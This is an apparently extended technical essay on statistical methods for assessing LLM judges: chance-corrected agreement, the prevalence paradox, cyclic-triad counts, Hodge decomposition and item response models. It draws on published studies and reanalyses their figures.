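Rerunning a judge under fixed conditions measures its random noise. Agreement between two judges is harder to interpret because both random noise and systematic differences lower it. For example, if five noiseless judges always answer "safe" and a sixth always answers "unsafe", two-thirds of the pairs of judges agree, yet Krippendorff's α is −0.2.

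*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. Six judges assessed 300 answers that GPT-4o-mini had written to requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was safe 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, but α was between −0.04 and −0.01. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice, so it was applying a different standard from the other judges. On requests involving violence or crime, where the standard is clearer, α for the same question was between 0.42 and 0.61.

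The same judge could look good or bad depending on which group of people supplied the labels. SummEval, a benchmark of article summaries, includes scores from experts and from crowdworkers. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an α of 0.798 among the experts for factual consistency with the article, but only 0.398 for relevance. Between experts and crowdworkers, α never exceeded 0.247.

### The prevalence paradox

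If the two runs still agree on 90 of 100 items but each now has 90 verdicts for A and 10 for B, expected agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. κ then falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44 and α to 0.45, even though the runs disagree as often as before. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and Young and Moody trace it to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti.

The counts make this less paradoxical. Both runs choose A on 85 items and B on 5, and they differ on the other 10. So at least one run chooses B on 15 items, and the two runs agree on only 5 of those. If the judge is meant to find the few items that deserve a B, it is not very repeatable at that task, and the raw agreement of 90% doesn't show this.

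With a more extreme split between labels, κ and α depend on a handful of verdicts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured how consistently each judge classified the 300 answers in English and five translations. Command-A's verdicts on whether an answer was a refusal had a raw agreement of 99.89% and an α of 0.00, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's had 99.88% and 0.86. A single stray "yes" among Command-A's 1,800 verdicts would produce exactly its figures. Seven "yes" verdicts would produce Gemini's, if six of them were for the same answer in all six languages. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time, so D_e was zero and α was undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high raw agreement in such cases reflects label frequencies rather than reliability. That is fair, but an α of 0.00 that depends on one verdict isn't evidence of unreliability either, because there were almost no refusals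 to test the judges on.

Young and Moody met the same problem with their five judges. On four of their eight collections of prompts, the majority verdict put over 99% of prompts in one category. Average agreement on these four ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, but Fleiss's κ was about zero or slightly negative, so they reported raw agreement for these collections and κ for the others. I would read the two ends of that range differently, because at 0.99 the judges rarely disagree, while at 0.85 around 15% of pairs of verdicts differ. A κ near zero then means that the judges' dissenting verdicts did not fall on the same prompts more often than chance would predict.

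Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different coefficient, AC1, in response to the paradox. It has the same form as κ but a different expected agreement. If π_k is the overall share of label k and there are K labels,

p_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k)/(K − 1).

AC1's chance-agreement term never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, and it falls as the labels become more unequal. For the 90/10 split it is 0.18, so AC1 = 0.72/0.82 = 0.88. For the 50/50 split it is 0.5, and AC1 equals κ.

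AC1 is popular because it avoids the low values of κ, but Menzner and Leidner stress that it rests on a different model and does not fix κ. AC1 can be well above zero even when raters' verdicts are independent of each other, and the weighted coin example shows by how much.

| Verdicts | Raw agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 labels, runs agree on 90 of 100 items | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
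| 90/10 labels, runs agree on 90 of 100 items | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90/10 labels, weighted coin | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

An AC1 of 0.88 is only 0.10 above a coin's score of 0.78. κ is the better choice for checking whether a judge's verdicts respond to the answers, because AC1 leaves in much of the credit for guessing that the correction was meant to remove. Menzner and Leidner consider neither coefficient universally preferable. They recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

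In pairwise comparisons, an evaluator can often avoid the paradox by randomising which answer comes first. RewardBench, a benchmark of paired good and bad answers, places the good answer first by default, so the correct label is always A. With that order, p_o and p_e both equal the judge's share of A verdicts, and κ is zero no matter how accurate the judge is. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, their judges' κ on RewardBench ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

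### Alpha over three runs

In October 2025, Haldar and Hockenmaier reported α for three judges that each judged the same material three times at a temperature of 0.6. They used equal distances for SummaC, where the judge decides whether or not a summary contradicts its source, and ordinal distances for MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie.

| Judge | SummaC, reruns | MT-Bench, reruns | MT-Bench, with people |
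|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 0.426 |

These values are low. On SummaC, about two-thirds of the variance in Llama's verdicts was random noise, so by the √α limit a single run could not exceed a κ of about 0.57 with any set of labels. α depended nearly as much on the task as on the model. On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges had high α for coherence and factual consistency but very low α for fluency.

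Adding worked examples to the SummaC prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or both changed α by less than 0.015. Using more runs, up to ten in early experiments, made no significant difference either, as one would expect of a statistic based on pairs of runs.

People had an α of 0.478 on MT-Bench, so Qwen agreed with itself slightly more than people agreed with one another. The comparison is not quite fair to people, since different people have different tastes and nobody judged the same item twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting repeat judgments from the same person. All three model judges are small or old by current standards, so these figures shouldn't be applied to today's frontier models.

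### The 0.67 and 0.80 cut-offs

Haldar and Hockenmaier compare their results with 0.8, which they describe as the commonly accepted threshold of good agreement. The usual convention, associated with Krippendorff, requires 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows 0.67 for tentative ones. Landis and Koch's scale for κ is more generous: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary.

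There are good reasons not to apply these cut-offs to judges mechanically. In the worked example, 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.80 with balanced labels but falls below even the lower cut-off with a 90/10 split. Switching to AC1 would raise the second score above the cut-off, but *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in teeth, notes that nobody has established thresholds for AC1 and that a value that is good in psychology may be unacceptable in forensic work. A cut-off also does not account for the sampling error of κ, which is large when one label is rare.

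The acceptable amount of noise depends on how the verdicts are used. Menzner and Leidner describe the usual procedure with human annotators: several people label a shared sample, and once their agreement is good enough, they divide the rest of the data among them. Each remaining item then gets one label from one person, so it makes sense to require high reliability from single labels. Similar reasoning applies when an evaluator uses a judge to filter training examples one at a time. But a leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts per model, which cancels out much of the noise, so a judge with a rerun α of 0.6 may be adequate.

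### How much of the gap is chance?

The largest study to argue for chance correction is by Norman and colleagues (June 2026). In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, all at temperature zero. They turned off the models' reasoning where they could, or limited it, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

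Norman and colleagues call their main finding "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench, each judge's exact match with human labels was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its κ. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by this measure, exact match was 0.849 and κ was 0.511. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. By the formula for the size of the correction, an exact match of 0.849 with two equally common labels gives a gap of 15 points and a κ of about 0.70. With three equally common labels, expected agreement is only a third, so the gap is under 8 points and κ is about 0.77. Both values of κ are well above 0.511. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise expected agreement, but equal frequencies make it as low as possible.

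The study probably computed the two numbers on different sets of items. Its exact match excludes comparisons that people labelled as ties. The paper doesn't say whether κ excludes them too, but the judges could answer A, B or tie on MT-Bench, and Norman and colleagues put expected agreement at about a third, which makes sense only if ties are included. If κ did include ties, a κ of 0.511 implies raw agreement of about 0.67. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results give some support for this figure. On a subset of MT-Bench, apparently with ties kept, GPT-4 matched the human majority in 67.1% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 71.9%.

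On this reading, Gemini's exact match of 0.849 falls to about 0.67 when ties are put back in, and then to 0.51 after correcting for chance, with each step accounting for roughly half of the 34-point drop. Ties are difficult for judges, so omitting them raises the score, but that is a separate problem from guessing.

RewardBench is a useful check because it has only two labels and no human ties. Exact match there averaged 0.912, so the gap between exact match and kappa should average about 9 points. Norman and colleagues report about 10, and the difference may come from occasional ties in the judges' own verdicts. When the two metrics cover nearly the same items, "kappa deflation" roughly equals the error rate.

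Their recommendation to report κ is still sound. In their comparison of the 21 judges, κ ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, but from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The range may be narrower on MT-Bench partly because people disagree about its comparisons. If people's α with one another is only about 0.48, as Haldar and Hockenmaier found, even an excellent judge has little room to score above the others.

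### Bias that both sets of verdicts share

Of the judges that Norman and colleagues reran three to five times, eight had a rerun reliability above 0.95 on MT-Bench. Only two of these, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had a position bias (how far the first answer's share departs from 50%) above 0.10. The other six had biases between 0.004 and 0.057, so the highly reliable judges ranged from almost unbiased to the most biased in the study.

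The paper describes its rerun reliability as Krippendorff's α, but the figures look like raw agreement. Assuming that "self-consistency" in the paper means the average share of runs that match the majority, 5.7% of Minimax M2.7's verdicts over three runs differed from the majority verdict on the item. Nearly all of these must come from two-to-one splits, so the share of same-item verdict pairs that disagreed is twice as large, about 11.4%. That gives a raw agreement of 0.886 and an α of at most about 0.83. The published figure is 0.888, and the other judges' figures show the same pattern. The finding still holds after the correction, since α would be roughly 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

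The next table adds the swap disagreement, the share of items on which the verdict changes when the order of the answers is reversed.

| Judge, on MT-Bench | Rerun reliability | Position bias | Swap disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

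Qwen changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and Minimax changed 18.1%, but apparently for different reasons. Qwen hardly ever changed its verdict between identical runs, so nearly all of its changes must be an effect of order. Minimax would change about 11% of its verdicts on a plain rerun, so many of its changes are probably noise.

Whether α reflects a bias depends on the design of the experiment. A noiseless judge that always picks the first answer has an α of 1 if the evaluator shuffles the order across items, keeps it the same in every run and records which answer won. If the evaluator reshuffles the order in every run, α is about 0, because the verdicts then depend only on the shuffle. If the evaluator records only "first" or "second", every verdict is the same and α is undefined. Chance correction removes the agreement expected from guessing, but not the agreement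 that comes from a bias common to both sets of verdicts. A bias lowers the coefficient only when its cause differs between the two sets.

For this reason, Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the answers and making at least three reruns. Even if a judge's rerun reliability is above 0.95, they recommend checking that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable. None of this requires gold labels. Their protocol also includes testing on at least two benchmarks and reporting κ against human labels, which does require them.

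Swapping the answers does not test whether a judge prefers longer ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.0103 for any judge, and suggest that a preference for long answers is no longer a major concern with prompts like theirs. But this correlation doesn't hold quality fixed, so a judge that favoured length could still show a correlation near zero if the longer answers in the data were somewhat worse. Computing κ between two judges would not reveal a length preference that both share, because κ counts the resulting matches as genuine agreement.

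## Counting cycles in pairwise verdicts

Flip rates and chance-corrected agreement compare verdicts on the same item, but verdicts on different items can also contradict one another. In a cycle, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

If the right verdicts on a set of answers form a ranking, every cycle contains at least one wrong verdict, whatever the ranking is. Counting cycles requires only one run on each pair, or 45 verdicts for ten answers. Each request is different, so cached replies don't affect the count.

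Cycles give a lower bound on the error rate. At least one of the three verdicts in a cycle is wrong, and every pair belongs to the same number of triples. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore at least a third of the share of cyclic triples. If 9% of triples are cyclic, at least 3% of the verdicts are wrong. The true error rate may be much higher, because a judge that ranks answers only by length produces no cycles.

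### The coefficient of consistency

Kendall and Babington Smith proposed the count in 1940 to assess human judges. According to *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix*, the test comes from sensory testing, in which people choose between pairs of objects.

Suppose a judge compares n answers in all possible pairs, without ties, and answer i wins s_i times. In a triple that fits a ranking, exactly one answer beats the other two, while in a cycle none does. Answer i beats both of the others in C(s_i, 2) triples, where C(s, 2) = s(s − 1)/2 is the number of ways to choose two things out of s. Subtracting these triples from the total leaves the cycles:

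T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s_i, 2), with C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.

An evaluator therefore needs only each answer's number of wins. As Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, recount, Kendall and Babington Smith also proved that the largest possible number of cycles, T_max, is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Their coefficient of consistency is

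ζ = 1 − T/T_max.

The coefficient ζ is 1 when the verdicts contain no cycles of three and 0 when they contain as many as possible. Any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so if ζ = 1, all the verdicts fit a single ranking.

For example, suppose five answers have 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins. There are ten triples, and the sum is 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 9, so T = 1. The largest possible number of cycles is (125 − 5)/24 = 5, and ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The top two places are clear, and the cycle is among the three answers with one win each.

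### Why ζ depends on the number of answers

The three verdicts on a triple of answers have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that flips a coin for every verdict therefore makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average. Its expected ζ is 1 − (n − 2)/(n + 1) = 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. This is 0.5 with five answers and about 0.09 with 31, so a ζ of 0.5 is no better than chance with five answers but far better than chance with 31.

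The same problem affects useful judges. Suppose a true ranking exists and the judge gets each pair wrong independently with probability e. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show that the expected share of cyclic triples is e(1 − e), which is also the variance of a single verdict. The table compares the coin with a judge with e = 0.1.

| Answers | T_max | Expected ζ, coin | Expected ζ, 10% errors | Chance that the coin makes no cycles |
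|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 12% |
| 7 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 140 | 0.19 | 0.71 | almost 0 |
| 31 | 1,240 | 0.09 | 0.67 | almost 0 |

The second judge is equally good in every row, but its expected ζ falls from 0.91 to 0.67. With five answers, the coin reaches a ζ of 0.8 or more 23% of the time, so the worked example above is weak evidence that the judge is useful.

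The cyclic share of triples, r, doesn't have this problem, since its expected value for a coin is 25% at any size. An evaluator who prefers a coefficient can use 1 − 4r, which averages 0 for the coin. ζ approaches this coefficient as n grows. For the judge with 10% errors, 1 − 4r is 0.64, the same as the rerun α of the judge in the last section that departed from its usual verdict 10% of the time, because both coefficients divide the same noise by 0.25, the variance of a fair coin.

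A constant error rate is a simplification. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles are more common among answers of similar quality, so the same judge will produce more cycles on a set of evenly matched answers than on a varied set.

The order of presentation also affects the number of cycles. If a judge always picks the first answer and the evaluator randomises the order for each pair, the verdicts are effectively random and about a quarter of triples are cyclic. But if the evaluator always shows first the answer that comes earlier in a fixed list, the same judge produces a ranking with no cycles, and ζ is 1.

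### Missing comparisons and ties

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so evaluators often compare only some of them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, estimate ζ from the triples in which all three comparisons happen to be present. The share of these triples that are cyclic estimates r, and then

ζ ≈ 1 − r × C(n, 3)/T_max.

(One equation in the paper divides the number of cycles by the number of pairs to get r. This appears to be a misprint, since the text describes r as a share of triples.)

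If the program includes each pair with probability p, a triple is complete with probability p³. With 40% of pairs, only 6.4% of triples are complete, but that is still about 363,000 triples for 325 items. These triples are far from independent, because each item appears in thousands of them. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's results imply that if the items are a sample from a larger population, the error in the cyclic share usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. Their paper also gives a method for calculating confidence intervals for ζ.

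The estimate requires complete triples, but a design can be good enough for ranking without any. David's *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs* cites Kendall's two minimum requirements for an incomplete set of comparisons: every object should appear equally often, and a chain of comparisons should link all the objects. Ten answers in a ring, each compared only with its two neighbours, meet both requirements but contain no complete triple.

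Some common designs cannot reveal this kind of inconsistency. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare new answers only with stored answers, so their comparisons contain no loops. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows that data without loops always fit a ranking perfectly. To look for cycles, an evaluator has to also compare the new answers with each other.

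If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, the verdicts are inconsistent in a weaker sense, and the formula for T doesn't cover them. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count to these cases. Allowing ties raises the largest possible number of inconsistent triples among four items from two to all four, so a ζ computed with ties allowed isn't comparable with one computed without them.

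### Strongly connected components

Another way to measure cycles is to count the answers in them. The comparisons form a graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each one. A strongly connected component of this graph is a group of answers, as large as possible, in which every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows. These groups form a ranking, but the verdicts give no clear order within a group.

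In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to measure judges and clean the judges' training data. Their test set had seven models' answers to each AlpacaEval question. The judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, they recorded a tie, with arrows in both directions. Their measure is the share of answers in components of three or more, leaving out components made up entirely of ties. For Qwen2.5-Max it was 67.96%.

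The share of triples that were cyclic may be much lower than 67.96%. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. That one verdict puts all seven answers in one component, so the measure is 100%, but only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic and ζ is 0.64. Ties raise the figure as well. If the judge consistently prefers B to C, but its verdict changes with the order when it compares either of them with A, all three answers count as non-transitive, although the verdicts after the swap form no strict cycle. The 67.96% therefore mixes cycles with swap disagreement, probably to a large extent.

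To clean the training data, Yu and colleagues ranked the answers within each component by their wins and removed the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Judges trained on the full data averaged 64.28% on the measure, while those trained on the cleaned data averaged 50.50%. Removing a random fifth of the data made little difference.

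Agreement with people, however, rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. So a judge can become much more coherent without becoming much more accurate, and the two can even move in opposite directions. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o produced fewer cycles than the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, but asking judges to reason step by step before choosing increased both their accuracy and the number of cycles they produced.

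### Splitting the data into a ranking and a cyclic part

Cycle counts don't reflect how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another, so a cycle of three near-ties counts as much as a cycle of three confident verdicts. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposed a method that uses the strength of each preference and also works with missing comparisons.

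Let Y_ij be the margin by which answer i beats answer j, for example an average difference in scores, with Y_ji = −Y_ij. The method gives each answer a score q_i, choosing the scores that minimise

Σ w_ij (Y_ij − (q_i − q_j))²,

where w_ij is the number of comparisons of i with j. The differences q_i − q_j are the part of the data that fits a ranking, and what remains is the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their (weighted) sums of squares add up to the total for the data.

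Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1. The margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. If each margin were the difference between two items' scores, the sum would be 0. The method spreads this excess equally over the three comparisons, 1 point each. This leaves a ranking part in which A is ahead of B by 2, B is level with C, and A is ahead of C by 2. The sum of squares is 8 for the ranking part and 3 for the cyclic part, which together equal the original 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. About 27% of the variation is therefore cyclic, even though the wins and losses alone fit the ranking A, B, C and give ζ = 1.

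When comparisons are missing, the cyclic part divides further into the "curl", which measures inconsistency within complete triples, and the "harmonic" part, which measures inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. This full split is called the Hodge decomposition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency is in the curl, an evaluator can trust the broad ranking but not the order of items ranked close together. Their example is a group of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first.

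The extra information can make detection much more likely. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten graded comparisons per pair and planted two overlapping cycles. A test based on the number of cycles detected a problem in only 7.8% of simulations, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. A test based on the size of the cyclic part detected one in 81.8%. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same split into a statistical model of win probabilities, which suits judges that only pick a winner.

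The method needs margins, which a single pass of wins and losses doesn't supply. If every win counts as a margin of 1, then A beating B and B beating C imply that A beats C by 2. The recorded margin is only 1, so even a perfect ranking has a cyclic part. For the same reason, Pokharel and colleagues' description of ζ as a summary of the size of the curl is only loosely true. An evaluator can get margins by asking for graded preferences or by running each pair several times.

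### Cycles within a run and rank changes between runs

Pokharel and colleagues (June 2026) asked whether a judge with few cycles also produces stable rankings. In principle, neither property implies the other. A judge that draws a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison according to it makes no cycles, but its rankings are unrelated from run to run. A judge that repeats the same contradictory verdicts in every run makes cycles but always produces the same ranking.

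The second possibility is realistic for language-model judges, so cycles don't necessarily indicate random noise. The first is less realistic because a method can only follow a random ranking if it retains that ranking between comparisons, and a judge starts each call afresh. If its verdicts on many pairs are noisy, the errors will usually conflict and produce cycles.

The experiment used three small models, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at a temperature of 0.1. The models compared people who needed help instead of grading answers. Three data sets came from homelessness services in St. Louis and covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. For these, the models chose the more vulnerable household. The fourth data set covered 500 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, and the models chose who should be seen first.

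Pokharel and colleagues ran each judge twice on each data set. Each run covered a random 40% of the pairs, about 97,000 comparisons for the families, and an algorithm turned the verdicts into a ranking. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means the rankings agree on 95% of pairs.

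| Judge | Young people, ζ | Young people, τ | Families, ζ | Families, τ | Emergency, ζ | Emergency, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Qwen | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ on all four data sets, including the single adults, and Qwen had the highest τ on all four. Qwen had the lowest ζ on the three data sets in the table. About 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. ζ changed by at most 0.01 between the two runs.

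The differences in τ between the models are less reliable than their ranking suggests. For the emergency patients, all three values lie within 0.003 of one another, and for the young people, Qwen's lead over Llama is about 0.001. Each value also comes from a single pair of runs. The table shows Qwen clearly ahead only for the families.

It's also unclear how much of the change in rankings comes from the judges. The two runs covered different random pairs, so the rankings would have differed somewhat even if every verdict were repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues show this by simulating comparisons of 30 items. τ was about 0.55 when each ranking used 20% of the comparisons, and it rose to 1 when both used all of them. The average estimate of ζ stayed near 0.86 throughout. Rerunning the same pairs would have isolated the judges' random noise and shown whether Qwen's cycles recur.

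Some of the cycles may come from the extraction step, in which a separate call to Qwen2.5-7B extracted each decision from the judge's reply. In the housing data, the judge had decided which household was more vulnerable, but the extraction model was prompted to identify which one the reply had selected for transitional housing.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the cyclic share stayed about the same in random subsets of different sizes. They conclude that, contrary to what standard models assume, the judges' errors don't become rarer as two cases get further apart in the ranking. This doesn't follow, because a random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so its chance of being cyclic is the same at every subset size, whatever causes the cycles. In their simulated model the share falls as the number of items grows, but there each new item extends the range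 of quality instead of falling within it.

The same fact does support their advice to start with all 435 comparisons among about 30 representative items and calculate ζ exactly. If ζ is high but rankings differ between runs, they recommend collecting more comparisons. If ζ is low, they say more data will not help. That is true of additional pairs, but running each pair several times and taking the majority verdict can help if the cycles come from random noise. For a judge that gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three runs lowers the error rate to 2.8% and the cyclic share from 9% to 2.7%. Majority voting would not remove cycles that recur in every run, and Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that random noise around a single ranking cannot explain all of language models' cycles.

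## Modelling the verdicts: item response theory

A raw score depends on the quality of the answer, how severe the judge is, and how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Suppose a lenient judge gives answer X a 4 and a strict judge gives answer Y a 3. If the strict judge scores 1.5 points lower on average on the answers that both have judged, Y is probably better than X. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, makes such corrections for all answers and judges at once. It gives each answer a latent quality, θ, and each judge a few parameters. Fitting the model means finding the values that best explain the observed scores, which requires no gold labels.

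Judges can differ greatly in severity. The 219-point gap in *LLM Judges as Raters* is between the most lenient of 12 judges, Llama 3.3 70B, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 977 Brazilian school essays, Llama's scores were on average 30 points higher than people's, and Claude's were 189 points lower. On four sets of English essays, the judges' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while those of two trained people differed by about 1%.

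If every judge scores every answer, severity moves all the averages equally and doesn't affect the ranking. Correcting for severity matters when different judges score different answers, or when there is a pass mark. Differences in sharpness matter even when every judge scores every answer, because a plain average gives a judge that scores almost at random as much weight as a good one.

### From the Rasch model to graded scores

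The simplest item response model is the Rasch model. In an exam, it sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))), where θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For language-model judges, the answer being judged replaces the student, and the judge replaces the question. The formula then gives the probability of a "yes" verdict, and b is the judge's severity. An answer with θ = 1 gets a "yes" with probability 0.73 from a judge with b = 0, and 0.38 from a judge with b = 1.5. The log-odds of a "yes" are θ − b, so b cancels when two answers are compared, and the difference in their log-odds is the same for every judge.

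The many-facet Rasch model adds further facets and allows more than two score levels. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use the form

ln[P(k + 1)/P(k)] = θ − s − d − t_k,

where s is the judge's severity, d is the difficulty of getting a high score on the criterion in question (such as fluency), and t_k is the difficulty of the step from score k to k + 1. If one judge is 0.5 more severe than another, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 0.61 times as large (e^−0.5), for every answer and at every step.

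Real judges are less regular than this. On two of the four English essay sets in *LLM Judges as Raters*, all 11 judges were more severe towards strong essays than towards weak ones, on a third there was no such pattern, and on the fourth most judges showed the reverse. The graded response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969, is more flexible. It gives each judge its own discrimination, a, and its own thresholds, b_k:

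P(Y ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))).

A scale from 1 to 5 has four thresholds, for scores of at least 2, 3, 4 and 5. For a judge with a = 1.5 and thresholds −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an answer with θ = 0.5, the probabilities of reaching the four thresholds are 0.90, 0.68, 0.32 and 0.10. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each score, shown in the first row of the table. The other rows each change one thing about the judge.

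| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, thresholds −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Stricter: thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| Sharper: a = 5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 3.0 |

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) derive the formula by assuming that the judge gives the score whose band contains θ plus a random error. The error has a standard deviation of about 1.8/a.

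This error includes everything that makes a judge's impression of an answer differ from θ, not only random noise between runs. Some of it may recur in every run, so a judge whose verdicts never change can still have a low a if its scores are only weakly related to the quality that the model infers from all the judges together.

### Weighting judges by their discrimination

The judges' parameters and the answers' qualities are both unknown at the start, so *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates them in turn. It begins with rough values for the judges' parameters, works out which values of θ are plausible for each answer given its scores, uses these to improve the judges' parameters, and repeats. Judges whose scores rise and fall with those of the others get a high a. An answer's estimated quality is roughly a weighted average over judges, where each judge's weight is proportional to a² times a factor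 that is largest when the answer's quality is near the judge's thresholds. Other things being equal, a judge with a = 0.5 gets a ninth of the weight of one with a = 1.5.

Ahn tested this on 100 random panels of five judges, drawn from ten models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used human scores only to check the results. For 1,600 article summaries from SummEval, the correlation with human scores was 0.543 for the plain average and 0.568 for the statistical model. The correlation rose from 0.703 to 0.729 for 360 chat replies, but only from 0.434 to 0.439 for 19,725 translations. The statistical model also did better than the plain average with samples of only 50 answers.

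These gains are consistent but small. On SummEval, dropping the highest and lowest scores for each answer before averaging reached 0.558, which captures more than half of the improvement without estimating any parameters. The model helps most when the judges differ a lot in reliability. Ahn shows, for a simplified version of the model, that the accuracy lost by plain averaging grows with the square of the relative spread in the judges' reliability. Doubling the spread roughly quadruples the loss and cuts the number of answers the model needs to beat the average to about a quarter.

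### Prompt variants as test questions

Choi and colleagues (ICML 2026) use the graded response model to study one judge at a time. They made four versions of each judging prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They treat the versions as test questions and the answers being judged as test-takers. Each version has its own a and b_k, but an answer's θ is the same under all four. Seven judges scored text and images on 20 criteria at temperature zero: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models.

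The first phase of their method needs no human scores and uses two statistics. The first is marginal reliability,

ρ = Var(θ̂)/(Var(θ̂) + mean of σ²),

where θ̂ is the estimated quality of an answer and σ² is the variance that expresses the uncertainty of that estimate. The second is a variation index, C_V. For each version of the prompt, they group the answers by score, calculate the variance of θ within each group and combine these variances into one average. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. A judge passes on a criterion if ρ is at least 0.7 and C_V is at most 0.10.

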